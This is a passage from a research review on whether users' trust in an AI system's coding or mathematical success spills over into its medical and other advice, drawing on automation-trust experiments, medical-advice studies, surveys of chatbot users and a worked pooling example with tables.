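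### What do the earlier findings predict?

A shared name and interface should encourage people to trust all of a system's work as one unit. A user can type questions about code and chest pain into the same box. When one part of a flight failed, passengers also lost trust in very different parts, so belonging to the same unit may matter even when the parts do different jobs. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people form overall expectations of an AI system that does many tasks. But all their participants used a single assistant, so the experiment did not test whether separate names or interfaces would reduce the carry-over. The smart-home experiment compared one voice with four, and the single voice was associated with a contrast effect or a late correction rather than contagion.

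Success at code or mathematics should raise users' expectations of an AI system's advice. The main support is an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, in which people carried trust between unrelated tasks. If users judge AI by what people find hard, as Dreyfuss and Raux argue, a difficult proof should raise their expectations more than a simple sum. But evidence for pull-up is scarce, and the experiments with robots and with single answers from language models found that trust spread mainly between similar tasks. Someone who has just watched an AI system write a program may therefore raise their expectations of its spreadsheets more than of its diagnoses.

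Users who get no feedback are unlikely to correct an expectation that has risen too far. In the experiment with four drones, students who received no accuracy figures or feedback trusted the faulty drone about as much as the three perfect ones. Even with feedback after every round, people in Biswas and colleagues' experiment corrected their beliefs too slowly. A user who never learns whether advice was right has even less evidence to go on, although a doctor's second opinion or a news story about AI errors may provide some.

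Users will probably also check advice less as their trust grows. Muir and Moray found that milk-plant operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. This may do limited harm with code, because using a program partly tests it. But checking advice takes extra work, such as reading a medical guideline or paying a lawyer. A user who skips that work finds fewer errors, so has fewer reasons to start checking again.

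A user who sees the AI fail at coding will probably trust its advice less, even when the advice is sound. The gauge and drone experiments support this pull-down effect more strongly than any experiment supports pull-up, though they used separate aids. Madhavan and colleagues found pull-down within a single aid, where errors on easy trials lowered trust on difficult ones. A mistake in a simple program could therefore reduce trust in the system more than a mistake in a complicated one.

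### How much would trust in advice rise?

An example with invented numbers shows how much the pooling weight matters. Suppose a user sees that an AI system's code works 95% of the time. Its advice is right 70% of the time, but the user cannot see this and initially guesses 60%.

The pooling formula from the first section assumed that people knew how reliable each aid was. This user does not, so the initial guess replaces the advice's own reliability, and the observed success at code replaces the group average:

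trust in advice = (1 − *w*) × initial estimate for advice + *w* × observed success at code

With a pooling weight of 0.5, trust in the advice is half of 60% plus half of 95%, or 77.5%. With a weight of 0.8, it is 88%. The table also gives the results for a user whose initial estimate was correct.

| Pooling weight | Trust in advice, initial estimate 60% | Trust in advice, initial estimate 70% | Wrong answers left unchecked per 100, initial estimate 60% |
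|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 70% | 18 |
| 0.3 | 70.5% | 77.5% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 23 |
| 0.8 | 88% | 90% | 26 |

The last column assumes that users check advice as often as they expect it to be wrong, choose which answers to check at random, and spot every error in the answers they check. Without pooling, the user checks 40 answers in 100 and misses 18 of the 30 wrong ones. At a weight of 0.8, the user checks 12 and misses 26.

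The formula does not include the advice's true reliability, so at a weight of 0.5, trust would be 77.5% whether an update made the advice right 50% or 90% of the time. Without feedback, trust would still be 77.5% after a thousand questions. Feedback would move it towards the true rate. If the user held the 77.5% belief as firmly as if they had seen ten results, and then learned that seven of the next ten answers were right, Bayes' rule would lower trust to about 74%.

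Some pooling makes the first user's estimate more accurate, because the initial guess was 10 points too low. The estimate matches the true 70% at a weight of about 0.29. The user ends up further from the truth than before seeing any code only if the weight exceeds about 0.57. Any pooling causes overtrust in a user who began with the correct estimate.

If the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues measured, 3.0 to 4.3 points for every 10, also held between code and advice, the weight would be about 0.3 to 0.43. Trust would then be about 70% to 75% for the user who started at 60%, and about 78% to 81% for the user who started at 70%. That would cause some overtrust, but much less than a weight of 0.8 would. The weight could be smaller if people see code and medicine as very different. Participants saw only ten results per task, so it could also be larger for users who have watched the system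 succeed for months.

The same formula gives the amount by which a failure in code lowers trust in advice. If the 95% comes from 20 programs, a failure on the next one lowers it to about 90.5%. At a weight of 0.5, trust in advice then falls by about 2.3 points, although the advice has not changed. The fall would be larger if users counted failures more heavily than successes, as the earlier work on single machines suggests they may.

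### Can people recognise bad medical advice?

The example assumes that users cannot tell good advice from bad by reading it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions patients had sent to an online health service. Physicians had classed the AI system's answers by accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people without medical expertise each read ten questions and answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI system had written the answers.

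Readers rated the trustworthiness of the accurate AI answers at 4.26 out of 5 and the inaccurate ones at 4.06. Doctors' answers scored 3.85, which was not significantly different from the score for the inaccurate AI answers. Readers considered 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, and 87% of the inaccurate ones. They were about as willing to follow the inaccurate advice as the accurate advice.

These results support the assumption that people learn little about whether advice is accurate from reading it. They are not evidence of pull-up, because readers did not know that any particular answer came from an AI system and had not seen that system succeed at another task. People can trust bad advice simply because it is clear and sounds plausible. The answers came from GPT-3, a much older model than those in use now. The "inaccurate" group also included answers that physicians mostly considered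 doubtful rather than definitely wrong.

Expertise helps people resist wrong advice from AI, but not every time. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of medical questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with an AI system's help. Physicians who had been right on their own resisted the system's wrong advice about 65% of the time.

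Citations seemed to make a large difference. Physicians resisted 92% of the wrong advice that had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the wrong advice that had one. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time when a citation supported it, compared with 34% when none did. Physicians may therefore treat a citation as a substitute for checking. However, the physicians judged whether a citation supported the answer, so those who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to accept its citation as support.

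Warnings can lower trust without helping people decide when to use the advice. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual short disclaimer or detailed information about the risks of AI, with examples of inappropriate health answers. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the detailed information. People's confidence in deciding when to use AI for health questions did not differ significantly, averaging 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the detailed information.

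The detailed information made people less inclined to prefer AI over a web search for medical questions and for help with living with an impairment, but not for emotional companionship. This may be because trust varies by task, but people might also keep preferring AI for company even if they trusted it less, since a web search offers little companionship.

### Do people keep separate expectations for different subjects?

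Some research suggests that people judge automation differently depending on what it is for, which should limit how much their trust in an AI's code raises their trust in its advice. Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, asked students, US military cadets and older adults to read 16 short stories about automated devices, including a weather radio, a cash machine, a collision-avoidance brake and a pacemaker. In each story the device either worked or failed, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the character should trust it.

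Students' trust ratings averaged about 5 for consumer electronics and transport, but about 4 for banking and health. The gap was wider among older adults, who rated transport at 6.3 and health at 3.8. Cadets' trust did not differ significantly between the four fields overall, but it did depend on what a health device was for. They rated devices that only provided information at 6.2 and devices that acted by themselves at 2.7. The computer science students who used an AI agent made a similar distinction between its advice and its actions.

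These results are good evidence that people start with different expectations in different fields. They do not show that success in one field leaves trust in another unchanged, because each story featured a different device, so nobody saw the same system work in two fields. In the worked example, a low expectation of health advice would lower the user's initial estimate, but the user could still raise it after watching the system write code.

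Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. According to the abstract, the research included four online laboratory studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. One study covered 26 tasks. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) gives two of them as examples, estimating air traffic (objective) and recommending music (subjective).

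Castelo, Bos and Lehmann explain in a later article, *Let the Machine Decide*, that people credit machines with logic but not with emotion or intuition. A user who thinks business strategy depends on intuition may therefore give little weight to an AI system's mathematical ability when asking it for strategy advice.

Castelo and colleagues also found that describing a task as more objective increases trust in algorithms. Boston University's summary of the research, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, describes two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. People were more likely to click on the one that presented objective, quantifiable data as the best way to choose a partner. An AI system's skill at mathematics might similarly increase trust in its advice, though nobody appears to have tested this. If the system answers a question about strategy with probabilities and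 a spreadsheet, users may begin to see the question as a calculation and extend their trust in the system's calculations to its answer.

People's reluctance to trust algorithms with subjective tasks may also have weakened, or may depend on how researchers measure it. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they were told about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the answers from people.

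### What do surveys of AI users show?

In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 about their trust in information from AI chatbots. The table shows the share who trusted this information at least somewhat.

| Topic | Share who trusted chatbots at least somewhat |
|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% |
| Climate change | 69.8% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% |
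| Health | 66.9% |
| Elections | 63.0% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% |

Relationships stand out, as one would expect from Castelo and colleagues' findings, since people associate the topic with emotion. The other five topics are within 8 percentage points of one another, even though they require different kinds of knowledge. This narrow range could result from pooling, or people could be judging each topic separately and finding chatbots about equally reliable on all five. Each participant rated only two of the six topics, and the survey did not ask about code or mathematics.

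People who used chatbots at least weekly were more likely to trust chatbot information on every topic, with odds 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other people. If half of the less frequent users trusted chatbots on a topic, odds 3.3 times as high would mean that about 77% of weekly users did.

Most weekly users also said they used chatbots very often for practical tasks, which included writing text, coding and factual searches. Success at these tasks may have raised their trust in other information from chatbots. This would be pull-up if they came to trust that information more than it deserved. It is equally possible that people who already trusted chatbots chose to use them more. A single survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

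Bouyzourn and Birch came closer to testing the link between code and other tasks because they asked the same people about several uses of one system. In their study, 115 students at the University of Edinburgh rated their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5 for 11 tasks, and also rated their overall trust in it. Average trust was 3.01 for coding, 2.86 for gathering information, 2.52 for solving problems and 2.19 for finding sources.

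Students who trusted ChatGPT more for coding did not clearly trust it more overall (the correlation was 0.09 and not significant). Trust in its ability to find sources had the strongest correlation with overall trust, at 0.31, even though ChatGPT was known for inventing references. These results count against the idea that success at code determines people's general opinion of an AI system. A modest influence is still possible, because with 115 students the true correlation could be as high as about 0.27.

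Bouyzourn and Birch do not report how trust in coding was related to trust in each of the other tasks, and they did not ask about medicine, policy or business strategy. They also surveyed each person only once, so their data cannot show how trust changes when someone watches the system succeed or fail. Even a strong correlation between trust in code and trust in advice could reflect a general readiness to trust AI.

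Students' overall trust in ChatGPT averaged about 3.2, higher than the average for any single task and well above the average of about 2.7 across all 11. The comparison is rough because the two questions used differently worded scales, but it suggests that students' general impression of ChatGPT was not just the average of their opinions about each use. A researcher who asks only about "trust in AI" could miss how little people trust it for some tasks and which experiences shaped their overall view.

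### How do chatbots differ from gauges?

Predictions for chatbots also depend on how far the gauge experiments apply to them. The table lists the main differences and their probable effects.

| | Gauge experiments | Chatbots | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the work | Separate aids | One system | More trust and distrust spread, some of it justified |
| Tasks | The same job on every gauge | Jobs as different as code and medicine | Less spreads |
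| Feedback | The operator can read the gauge | The user may never learn whether advice was right | Misplaced trust or distrust lasts longer |
| Alternatives | The operator watches several gauges at once | The user can often take time and ask someone else | Less spreads, if pressure encourages pooling |
| Form of the answer | A signal or silence | A fluent explanation | People trust bad advice more, even if nothing spreads |
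| Length of use | A single experiment | Often months or years | Users learn to separate tasks that give feedback, but not the others |

The first two differences have opposite effects. A system's success at code is some evidence about its medical advice, but coding and giving medical advice are much less alike than reading one gauge and reading another. An experiment with gauges can therefore overstate how far trust spreads from code to medicine and understate how much of that spread is reasonable.

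Without feedback, a user who overestimates the advice may never discover its errors, and one who gives up on sound advice after a coding failure may never find out that it was sound. Longer use helps only if it brings evidence about the advice itself. After a year of programming with an AI system, a user may know which kinds of code to check but not how good the system's medical advice is.

Chatbots also make errors that resemble false alarms and misses. Telling a healthy person to see a doctor is like a false alarm, and the visit may reveal the error. If a chatbot leaves out a warning about a dangerous symptom, the error is more like a miss, and nothing prompts the user to look for it. If false alarms spread more distrust than misses here too, as they did in the eight-gauge experiment, an overcautious system could lose users' trust across many subjects, while one that omits important warnings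 keeps it.
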